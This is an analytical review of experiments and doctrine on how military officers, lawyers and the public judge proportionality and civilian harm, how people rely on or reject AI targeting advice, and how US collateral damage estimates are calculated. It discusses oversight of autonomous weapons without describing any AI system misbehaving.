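| Group | Headquarters, median | Headquarters, middle half | Air base, median | Air base, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
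| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

About a quarter of these officers would accept no more than 30 deaths to destroy the headquarters, and about a quarter would accept 200 or more. A few gave very large numbers, which raised the officers' mean to 11,448. The full range of answers was wider, because the table leaves out everyone who answered "none" or "almost any number". For the headquarters, it includes only the 99 officers and 66 academics who named a number, a minority of each expert group.

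Statman and colleagues proposed a modest standard for agreement: the middle half of a group's answers should span a range no larger than the median. If the median was 50, for example, a middle half from 30 to 80 would pass. They split the academics and officers by nationality, and every group failed. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range 1.15 times their median for the headquarters. For American officers, the range was 5.43 times the median. The researchers chose the standard themselves, but the American officers would have failed a somewhat looser one too.

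The officers' answers differed by nationality but not meaningfully by combat experience, and the academics' answers did not differ meaningfully by field. Israeli officers accepted fewer deaths than American officers and agreed with one another more, although both groups learn the same rule. The researchers suggest that these two differences are linked, because people distinguish less finely between large numbers than between small ones, so answers in the hundreds will vary more than answers in the tens.

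The experts did better at responding to relevant facts. On average, academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters, the more valuable target, than for the air base, as the proportionality rule implies they should, while the public showed no clear difference. However, the officers' median was 50 deaths for both targets.

The remaining test was whether irrelevant facts changed participants' answers. Some participants read that the army expected the attack to kill about 30 people. This forecast should not affect the maximum number of deaths a person would accept, but it could act as an anchor, a number that pulls estimates towards it. The researchers also varied the order of the two targets and whether the attack lay in the past or the future. They report that the anchor changed the answers of the academics and the public but not the officers, though the results in their appendix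 support this only weakly. Of the nine effects listed there (three irrelevant facts for each of three groups), only two are significant even at the lenient 10 percent level, where chance alone would produce about one, and neither is an effect of the anchor. The estimate for the officers is also so imprecise that the anchor may have affected them as much as it seemed to affect the academics.

### What better probabilities could not fix

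The participants did not have to work out any probabilities, so trouble with probabilities cannot explain their disagreement. An officer who accepts 200 deaths values the headquarters, relative to civilian lives, nearly seven times as highly as one who accepts 30. If the same gap separated them over the brigade's launch, and the stricter officer's break-even probability was 50 percent, the more permissive officer's would be 13 percent. A marked vehicle in the farming district has a 28 percent chance of being a launcher, so under the break-even rule the more permissive officer would launch and the stricter one would refuse. A course in statistics would not reduce this disagreement, because it would remain even if both had done the sums correctly.

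The scenarios described harm to people living nearby as "possible", but participants then had to assume that the attack would kill civilians, and they were given no probability. The study therefore cannot show whether officers treat a 10 percent chance of killing 50 people like the certain death of five, although the expected number of deaths is the same. The overseer of an autonomous weapon always has to weigh a chance of deaths rather than a certain number. Officers who agreed on the value of a headquarters might still disagree about how to treat a small chance of a disaster, so their answers about a real launch could vary more than those in the table.

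The military gain was also uncertain, but participants were given no figures for it. They read only that nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the outcome of the war or A's own losses. An officer who thought that losing the headquarters would cripple the invasion might accept 200 deaths, while a more sceptical colleague with the same values might stop at 30. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who wrote a reply for the Hebrew report, attributes part of the disagreement to a combination of differing estimates of the gain, conflicting moral intuitions and the vagueness of the rule. Better intelligence could reduce the part that comes from differing estimates. Researchers could measure that part by telling half the officers how many soldiers the attack would save and comparing the spread of answers in the two halves, but nobody appears to have done this.

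Short scenarios also leave out much of what a commander would know. Janina Dill, a political scientist who surveys people about proportionality, defended the method in Just Security in 2015. Her scenarios omit the choice of weapon and the steps taken to reduce harm. She accepts that this would be a problem if her respondents were judging military decision-makers, but she asks them to judge only the results of an attack. Most of Statman's participants were closer to the decision-maker's position, but they were told to assume that no less harmful method existed, which removes much of this problem.

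### Whether the rule needs a number

Sulitzeanu-Kenan said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that the team had hoped experts would say how many civilian deaths a given military gain permits. The experts could not, and he concluded that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

Amichai Cohen, an international lawyer at the institute, replies in the Hebrew report that the rule may never have been meant to produce a number. On the view he describes, it protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to take care. They must gather the intelligence a reasonable commander would gather, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows the most about its effects, and investigate afterwards. Cohen notes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attacker had also failed to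 take precautions.

This is good advice for the brigade, which can shrink the search area or wait until the farm workers have gone home. But it does not answer the question Statman's participants faced, which was whether the remaining deaths were too many when the attacker had no less harmful option.

Kremnitzer wants to make the weighing less vague. He would have commanders ask how many of their own civilians an enemy could acceptably kill for a similar advantage. He would also express the gain in lives saved wherever possible, and hold mock trials to create the precedents that real courts have not supplied. These ideas are easy to test. For example, an experimenter could ask half of a group of officers to consider the question about their own civilians first, and see whether their numbers are closer together than those of the other half. Kremnitzer also proposes a stricter rule that the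 advantage must be significantly more important than the harm. This would probably lower the number of civilian deaths officers would accept, but would not necessarily narrow the range of their answers.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman draw the more limited conclusion that the rule should forbid attacks whose harm is plainly excessive, which they think experts can still recognise, and that courts should rarely convict anyone over less clear cases. They suggest that a state whose existence is not at stake might refrain from attacking when in doubt, though they add that holding back can also lead to deaths. For most attacks, they would rely on the separate duty to cause no more harm than necessary. Their claim that experts can recognise plainly excessive attacks is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because neither scenario described such an attack. The indirect evidence for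 it is that few experts chose "almost any number".

Two years later, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan returned to the problem with the philosopher Stephen de Wijze. Their *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) argues that such wide disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who acts rather than from a rule or a calculation. This approach suits a decision with no agreed formula, and an army can train officers to take civilian deaths seriously. It is less help to a legal adviser when two conscientious commanders name 30 and 200 as the acceptable number of civilian deaths. The article has drawn little published response.

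### Lawyers and judges

Courts use a related idea of proportionality when a law or policy infringes a right to serve a public goal. Researchers have tested how consistently lawyers and judges apply it. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) presented a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza to 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them graduate law students and half working lawyers. Each expert read one of sixteen versions, each pairing one of four goals with one of four levels of harm to rights.

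The experts' judgments followed some of the relevant facts. Moving the suspects' car out of a built-up area, which reduced the danger to bystanders, raised the probability of a "proportionate" verdict by 24 percentage points. Preventing an attack instead of punishing one raised it by 20 points. But the probability did not measurably change when the plan would prevent a severe attack rather than an ordinary one, even though the rule requires comparing the size of the military gain with the civilian harm. The researchers caution that their wording or sample size may explain this.

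Statman's officers did respond to the value of the target, on average. One difference is that they saw two targets, while each lawyer saw a single plan. People may find it hard to judge a target's importance without a comparison. If so, a commander's staff could help by presenting the launch alongside a reference case, such as an earlier attack that a higher headquarters approved.

Judgments varied more with the experts' politics than with any of the facts. Experts who called themselves hawks judged the plan proportionate 91 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for centrists and 52 percent for doves. Because political views cannot be assigned at random, this is only a correlation, though a strong one. Hawks and doves adjusted their judgments to the facts by about the same amount and differed mainly in how likely they were to call the plan proportionate whatever the facts. Similar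 political differences among officers could explain part of the spread in Statman's study, which did not report their politics.

The lawyers also answered four separate questions: whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether it did so with the least infringement of rights, and whether the gain justified the harm. Kremnitzer recommends this fuller test for military attacks. When a plan had to pass all four questions rather than only the last, approval fell from 76 percent to about half. But the gap between hawks and doves did not shrink, and the experts did not become more responsive to the facts. The Israeli Supreme Court required a test of this kind for targeted killings in 2006, but *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* notes that the ruling did not make clear how to treat uncertainty about an attack's results.

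Van Aaken and Sarel (2022), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, gave differently worded versions of legal cases to administrative judges, law students and students of other subjects. The wording had very little effect on the judges' verdicts about proportionality. The judges were still susceptible to other biases in decisions unrelated to proportionality, which suggests that practice at a particular task protected them more than general carefulness did. A brigade commander who authorises two launches in a career would get little of that practice. Even judges who are unaffected by wording can also reach opposite verdicts on the same case.

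### Judging a launch by its outcome

The law requires investigators to judge a commander on the information available before the attack. In September 2009, German forces called in an American jet to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz in Afghanistan. Local people had gathered to siphon the fuel, and up to 142 people died, most of them civilians. German prosecutors cleared the officers who had called in the strike because they found that the officers had not known civilians were there.

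*Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) examined whether people can set the result aside in this way. One of its three scenarios was based on Kunduz. Everyone read the same facts about the decision, but some then learned that civilians had died and others that none had. *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) reports that every group showed some bias. People tended to call the attack unlawful if civilians had died and lawful if none had. Israeli students with combat experience were the least affected, and Australian officers also did comparatively well. Broude and Levy conclude that operational experience may protect people from this bias better than legal expertise does.

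When a weapon's behaviour is uncertain, outcome bias makes the overseer's record depend heavily on luck. If a hundred commanders each launch a munition with a 1 percent chance of a wrongful strike, all have taken the same risk, but on average one will be investigated for killing a civilian. Levy cites research showing that people take fewer risks when they know others will judge them in hindsight. Commanders might therefore refuse launches that the law allows, and their refusals would reflect fear of investigation more than how they weigh harm against gain.

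### When a death is only probable

The experiments closest to the overseer's problem put a probability on the harm, but their participants were members of the public. *What I don’t know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,204 people in all. In the scenario, an American pilot has followed an Islamic State weapons maker to a farmhouse in Iraq. A second person is inside, and the pilot can kill both or neither. In the first experiment, 24 percent of participants would fire if the second person was an innocent farmer, 78 percent if he was another fighter, and 59 percent if they knew nothing about him.

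Many participants had apparently assumed that the unknown person was an enemy. When the researchers asked 93 other people directly, 61 percent thought that the person belonged to Islamic State. The law requires that a person be presumed a civilian when there is doubt. The brigade's staff will not know who is standing beside a vehicle when the munition dives, and a briefing that leaves those people out could lead a commander to assume that they are enemies too.

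In another experiment, Danielson and colleagues told each of 297 people the chance that the second person was a fighter, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Support for firing rose with the probability, but slowly at first, from about 30 percent when he was certainly a civilian to 40 percent when the chances were even. These figures are rough because each step had only about 27 participants. Still, support was lower among people told the chance was 50 percent than among people given no information in the first experiment, which is a reason to give overseers the probability even when it is 50 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had also changed the target from a weapons maker to a leader.

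No published experiment appears to have presented serving officers with varying probabilities of civilian deaths. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studied officers at American war colleges, but it measured what makes them trust artificial intelligence.

### Choosing between a pilot and an autonomous drone

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka varied the risk from an autonomous weapon itself. They asked 999 Americans to choose a drone for a strike on an insurgent training camp in a Nigerian village. A human pilot would select the targets for one drone, and a computer program for the other. When the scenario gave no error rates, 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. A separate group of 300 people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the piloted one.

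Stating the drones' error rates changed many participants' choices. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled when participants were told that both drones had the same risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The odds rose another tenfold when the autonomous drone's risk was modestly lower, but making the difference much larger had no clear further effect. Participants seem to have considered which drone was safer but paid little attention to how much safer it was. Knowing which is safer is enough for choosing between two weapons, but the break-even rule depends on the size of the risk. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths also had no clear effect on their choices.

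In a later experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to the stated risk (summarised in the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*). Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other countries. The American participants in the earlier study had to pick one of two drones, so that study did not measure how many would have called off the strike.

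## Experiments and surveys on accepting or rejecting a machine's advice

Suppose the brigade keeps a working radio link to its munition. The software marks a vehicle under some trees as a launcher. An operator looking at the same picture thinks it is a tractor and has a few seconds to stop the attack.

Whether the operator should defer to the software depends on how often each is right. Suppose the operator is right about such vehicles 77 percent of the time and the software 90 percent, that launchers and tractors are equally common, and that the two make unrelated mistakes. The odds are then 77 to 23, or about 3.3 to 1, for the operator's view and 9 to 1 for the software's. Dividing 9 by 3.3 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance, that the vehicle is a launcher. If the software were right only 70 percent of the time, the same calculation would favour the operator's view. Where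 tractors far outnumber launchers, as in the farming district, the operator's doubts deserve much more weight.

A person can therefore judge well and still follow advice that turns out to be wrong, or reject advice that turns out to be right. Researchers who study automation bias and algorithm aversion usually count how often people do each. Those counts mix poor judgement with bad luck unless the participants could have checked the advice themselves.

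### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its experiment as the first direct test of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile. They had a guide to three identifying features: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

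In most rounds, an adviser then told the cadet whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile, and the cadet could keep the first answer or change it. The screen described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still undergoing both. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people who had done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey, all of them 25 or younger and university-educated.

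Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors using only the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Cadets failed to switch to the algorithm's correct answer in 44.4 percent of trials, compared with 45.1 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but equally prone to algorithm aversion.

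The conclusion about automation bias is well supported. The percentages are shares of all the easier trials in which the algorithm gave advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The 45 percent figure is much harder to interpret. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of about 258 such trials, or nearly nine in ten. Most of these cannot have been rejections of the advice, because the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so right advice usually matched their first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted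 the algorithm. A proper measure of aversion would count only the trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The matching 45 percent figures therefore do not show that the two groups were equally averse.

By a rough estimate from the published counts, the advice led to about 30 corrections and 20 new errors among cadets, and about 80 corrections and 143 new errors among the public. It is unclear why the public's new errors outnumbered their corrections, since they got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50, and so should have had about as many chances to be corrected as to be misled. The cadets usually started out right, so they had more chances to be misled than corrected. Their corrections still outnumbered their new errors, which suggests that they were selective about which advice they took, but the number of corrections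 is too uncertain to be sure.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it had not (4.6 percent). The civilians of the same age changed their answers equally often for tested and untested advisers. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made no clear difference to the cadets.

An overseer should care more about a system's test record than about whether it is a machine. But the cadets in this experiment had only a description of the testing, which was uninformative because the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. They trusted that description, as a commander might trust a manufacturer's claims. The experiment does not show whether they would have asked where the testing took place or how many trials it involved.

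### Why the cadets may have done better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random. Compared with the civilians, more of the cadets were men (72 percent compared with 43) and more were educated in science or engineering (59 percent compared with 36). The cadets all came from one country and were the 45 percent of students on a compulsory course who accepted an invitation to take part.

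The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become part of student life. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge. That is true of the first answer, but attitudes to a computer's advice could easily have changed in that time.

Skill at the task differed too. The civilians were close to guessing, so they had good reason to accept help from an adviser with "extensive testing". The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. But background in AI made no measurable difference in the same model. If lessons about AI had produced the cadets' advantage, people who knew more about AI should also have done better within each group.

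The experiment also left out much of what an overseer faces. Participants did not have to weigh any harm, and calling a friendly aircraft hostile counted the same as calling a hostile one friendly. The operator watching the munition may kill a tractor driver by following wrong advice, or leave a launcher free to fire by rejecting correct advice, so the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no alert. An operator might make this error by never looking at a vehicle that the software had not flagged.

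### When a little knowledge increases reliance

The civilians came from a much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The researchers scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz, what they had heard or read about the subject, and their experience with programming and AI applications. They then estimated how often the algorithm's advice led people to change their answers.

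People with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people in the middle of the scale and 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn connect this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are suspicious of it, beginners trust it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to rely on it.

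The curve shows only that people in the middle relied on the algorithm more, because a changed answer is not necessarily an error. Whether they relied on it too much depends on how good the advice was, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn come closest to measuring the quality of reliance among people who had done badly when practicing. In this group, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. This is good evidence that knowing a lot about AI goes with better use of its advice, but weaker evidence that knowing a little makes things worse than knowing nothing.

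The curve is also less certain at the highest scores than in the middle. Reliance peaked at about the average respondent's score, and three quarters of respondents scored below about a third of the maximum, so the low rate of reliance at the highest scores is based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents got both quiz questions completely right.

If the pattern holds for officers, a one-hour briefing on AI could make a sceptical overseer too ready to accept a machine's advice. An army could find out by giving the briefing to half of a class, chosen at random, then testing everyone on the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

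Among the 9,000 adults, those who trusted AI more than the median were substantially more likely to change their answers for a well-tested algorithm than for one still in testing. Extensive testing made little difference to those who trusted AI less. An overseer who distrusts such systems may therefore ignore test results, whether good or bad.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Asking officers whether they trust a system is easier than watching them use it. In October 2023, Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers at the American army and naval war colleges. They read nine short scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new technology that uses AI. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilian deaths, and who regulated the technology. The officers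 rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale after each scenario. This kind of survey, called a conjoint experiment, can separate the effects of features that usually occur together.

Officers' average trust, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for a technology with moderate precision and 0.70 for one with maximum precision, a gap of a little under half a point on the original scale. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was not fully autonomous. International regulation also raised their trust. Their answers were stable, since officers who saw the same scenario twice gave the same rating 87 percent of the time.

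Officers in the survey trusted a system more when it was labeled more precise. This is only partly reassuring, because the munition could get the top label for its 95 percent detection rate even though only 28 percent of its marks would be right in the farming district.

An overseer can also approve a system without trusting it. Lushenko (2023) calls this a serious problem in an article about American officers and military AI. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko suggests that military culture has taught senior officers to support such technologies because their superiors consider them essential for staying ahead of an adversary. If so, a commander might authorise a launch despite private doubts, and a survey of trust would not predict the decision.

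Lushenko also worked with the philosopher Robert Sparrow to survey cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). The survey covered, among other topics, what Sparrow calls minotaur warfare, in which an AI directs human soldiers. According to Kahn and colleagues, this line of research shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. They found a similar pattern in their own cadets, who were more excited about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers. Slightly more of these cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people.

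Adam Henschke, another philosopher on the podcast, distinguishes whether people trust a system from whether it deserves their trust. Surveys can measure only the first. An army can use them to learn which facts its officers care about and where a new system will meet resistance. To find out whether officers trust the right systems, researchers also need to know how often each system is right, which they cannot learn from attitude surveys about imaginary technologies.

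### Measuring how much of a decision is the human's

An operator with the power to stop every attack may still have little effect on what the weapon hits. Douer and Meyer designed their responsibility model to measure that effect. They define the human's share of a decision as the part of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's outputs are known:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

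Z is the outcome, such as whether the weapon attacks a vehicle, and Y is the software's classification of that vehicle. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An outcome as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once someone knows Y.

Suppose an operator reviews 100 vehicles. The software marks 50 as launchers and 50 as harmless, and the operator can override any mark. In each group, the operator agrees with 45 marks and overrides the other 5.

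1. The weapon attacks 50 of the 100 vehicles: 45 that the software marked as launchers and 5 that it marked as harmless. Someone who knew nothing about the software's marks could only guess which, so H(Z) is 1 bit.
2. Someone who knew the marks could predict the outcome correctly 90 percent of the time. The remaining entropy is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.
3. The human share is 0.47 divided by 1, or 47 percent.

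The measure assigns nearly half the responsibility to an operator who overrides one mark in ten. It gives a lot of weight to overrides because they make the outcome hard to predict from the software alone. If the operator overrode only one mark in a hundred, the share would be 8 percent.

The human share does not measure whether the overrides are good. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin for each vehicle would have a share of 100 percent. But a share near zero does show that the human hardly affects the outcome, which matters when an army cites that human as a safeguard. Douer and Meyer warn that such a person may be held legally liable, and feel guilty, for harm they contributed very little to.

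Once the brigade's munition is out of radio contact, the software alone determines each dive, so the human share is zero. The commander has still chosen the district, the time window and perhaps the threshold. The formula leaves these choices out of the human share because it counts their effects as part of the software's behaviour. It therefore measures an operator's role during an attack better than a commander's role before it.

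Douer and Meyer also calculated the share that an operator should have if they know exactly how good the software is and make the best use of it. This share depends mainly on whether the operator or the software is better at telling targets from other objects. They measure this ability as the distance between the bell curves of evidence for targets and for everything else. If the software's ability is more than twice the operator's, the ideal operator's share is below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. Apart from the time available, it makes no difference whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only stop it.

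### What happened when students worked with a machine

To see how people compare with this ideal, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, gave 60 students at Tel Aviv University a simulated factory job. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it was a sound item or a defective one. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a classification system's result. The students earned points for correct answers and lost points for mistakes, twice as many for a missed defect as for a false alarm.

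Half of the students had an easy version of the task, in which the lengths overlapped little, and half had a hard version. Each student did 100 trials with a good system and 100 with a poor one. The table gives the results as approximate percentages of correct answers, converted from Douer and Meyer's measure of ability. Nobody did the task without a system, so the "student alone" figures are what a perfect observer could achieve from the rectangles.

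| Student alone | System alone | Best possible together | Achieved together | Ideal human share | Actual human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 74% | 71% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 87% | 84% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 93% | 90% | 47% | 60% |

The students' share was close to the ideal in two of the four combinations and moderately above it when both the student and the system were good. It was far too high when students with the hard task worked with the good system. They should have relied almost entirely on the light, but they kept overruling it and ended up less accurate than the system alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability, as poor performers had in earlier experiments.

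In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two systems of equal ability but different thresholds. The designers had set one to match the students' priorities and the other to miss almost no defective items. The second system therefore showed red for 99.6 percent of defective items but also for 65 percent of sound ones. Its red light was right about half the time, and its green light 99 percent of the time.

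The ideal share with this cautious system was 73 percent, because its many false alarms leave more for the human to decide. The students' actual share was 85 percent. They responded to the red light about as they should have, but relied far too little on the green one. They rated the cautious system's ability to tell sound items from defective ones at 3.6 out of 7 and the other system's at 5.9, although the two were equally good at this.

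The same thing could happen to the brigade if it lowers the munition's threshold to miss fewer launchers. The software would mark more tractors as launchers. An operator who had seen many of these false marks might also stop trusting the software when it left a vehicle unmarked, and might order attacks on vehicles it had correctly ruled out.

Douer and Meyer also asked the students how much they felt they had contributed. Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the average answers closely followed the students' actual share, with a correlation of 0.94. But the students' sense of their own contribution depended most on how good they thought the system was, and less on what they had actually contributed. They also rated another person's responsibility lower when the system was better. An overseer who believes a weapon is excellent may therefore feel less responsible for what it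 does, although better software does not reduce a commander's legal duties.

The participants were students who judged rectangles for small rewards, and the score on the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right. They could learn within a few dozen trials how good the system was, but the brigade's operator would rarely get such feedback.

### When people and machines do worse together

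The students' loss of accuracy with the good system is part of a wider pattern. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, all published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to be less accurate than the better of the two when that was the AI, and more accurate when it was the human. Lushenko cites the review as a reason to think officers may expect too much from working alongside machines.

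The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and newer ones outperform people at many more tasks. That makes worse results more likely when a human approves or rejects the machine's answer. It is less clear that target recognition software outperforms people in the field. In the Pentagon's figures for Maven, which may be out of date, human analysts did much better than the software, especially in bad weather. An operator might therefore improve the software's results in fog but worsen them on a clear day.

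People can also depend too much on a good machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This seems to conflict with the Tel Aviv experiment, where students relied too little on the better system, but the difference in tasks may explain it. The students had one rectangle to judge, half a minute to look at it and nothing else to do. Someone who monitors a reliable system for hours, with other work waiting, has less reason to keep checking it and may stop.

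An army therefore cannot assume that its operators err in only one direction. It could test how they err by adding cases with known answers to exercises, giving correct advice in some and wrong advice in others, and recording each operator's own judgement before the advice appears. This would distinguish operators who reject correct advice from those who had already judged correctly, which the published figures for the cadets do not do. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best ways to reduce automation bias make people check the machine's output for themselves. People can do this only if they have other information to compare with the output.

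In Douer and Meyer's model, a human can contribute a lot even alongside a very capable machine if the human has information the machine lacks. An operator who sees only the munition's picture, with the software's box already drawn on it, has very little such information. A forward observer who can see the track, or a liaison officer who knows which farms are harvesting that day, could give the operator a reason, unavailable to the software, to stop an attack.

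## What the record of real operations shows

In the experiments, people mostly judged alone, from a few facts on a screen. A commander planning a real strike gets a collateral damage estimate that supplies much of the statistics. Investigators have reconstructed what several commanders knew when attacks went wrong.

### How a collateral damage estimate works

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure as five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Could the weapon's effects reach civilians or civilian objects? Could another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Is that number excessive, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

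An analyst answers these questions by working through up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a danger zone around the target. If nothing civilian lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If something does, the analyst usually moves to the next level, which has a smaller zone and more restrictions on the weapon.

| Level | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|
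| 1 | Whether anything civilian lies within a zone large enough for almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The same, with a zone sized for precision-guided weapons |
| 3 | The same, for one particular warhead and fuze |
| 4 | What kinds of building stand nearby, usually with the warhead set to explode underground or inside the target |
| 5 | How many civilians the attack would kill or injure |

A "low" estimate can still leave some risk. At the first three levels, the edge of the zone is where the chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open falls below 10 percent. The real risk just outside the zone is probably smaller, because the tables round distances up and allow for aiming errors, but an overseer who hears only the word "low" would not know that any risk remains.

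At level 5, the analyst estimates the casualties in each building with a simple formula:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Regional tables give how many people to expect in each type of building by day and by night. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors or close to the explosion, and 0.25 for people indoors in the outer half of the zone. Suppose a row of houses has 8,000 square feet of floor, with half in the outer half of the zone and the rest outside the zone. If the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and five at night, the estimate is 4 × 2 × 0.25 = 2 casualties by day and 4 × 5 × 0.25 = 5 at night.

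Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst compares these figures with the cutoff for civilian casualties in the rules of engagement. If the cutoff were 3, the analyst would add the restriction "Day attack only". If the figure for every version of the attack exceeds the cutoff, the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated it.

Some writers want this division of labour for autonomous weapons. A specialist does the calculations, and the commander receives a count of people instead of a probability. The analysts' training is short. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for lawyers, lists a 40-hour course that includes a four-hour examination.

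A single casualty figure doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier version of the instruction, required staff to tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind the measures for reducing harm. Both versions warn against presenting the estimate as a "casualty count".

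The cutoff values grew out of an incident on the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. A drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians. According to Defense Daily, US Central Command then wanted a number agreed in advance to settle such arguments. The limit was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of the Obama administration, it was zero for most targets, though it would have been 30 for a target like Osama bin Laden. Part of the commander's judgment was therefore settled in advance, because the cutoff fixed how many civilian casualties a type of target was worth before a strike needed higher approval.

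Asking a more senior commander did not always produce a second opinion. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily about waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15. By his account, Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". The Pentagon dropped cutoff values in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful, but Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, says there is strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to less harm. The current version of the instruction is classified.

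### What the estimate leaves out

The 2015 instruction assumes that weapons and their guidance systems will work as designed. It also leaves out secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off ammunition or fuel, and people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as drivers and pedestrians.

The calculation also leaves out mistaken identity, which causes most collateral damage incidents, according to a footnote in the instruction. The analyst has to confirm that someone has identified the target, but is not responsible for identifying it. The circles and tables therefore cover only harm around correctly identified targets.

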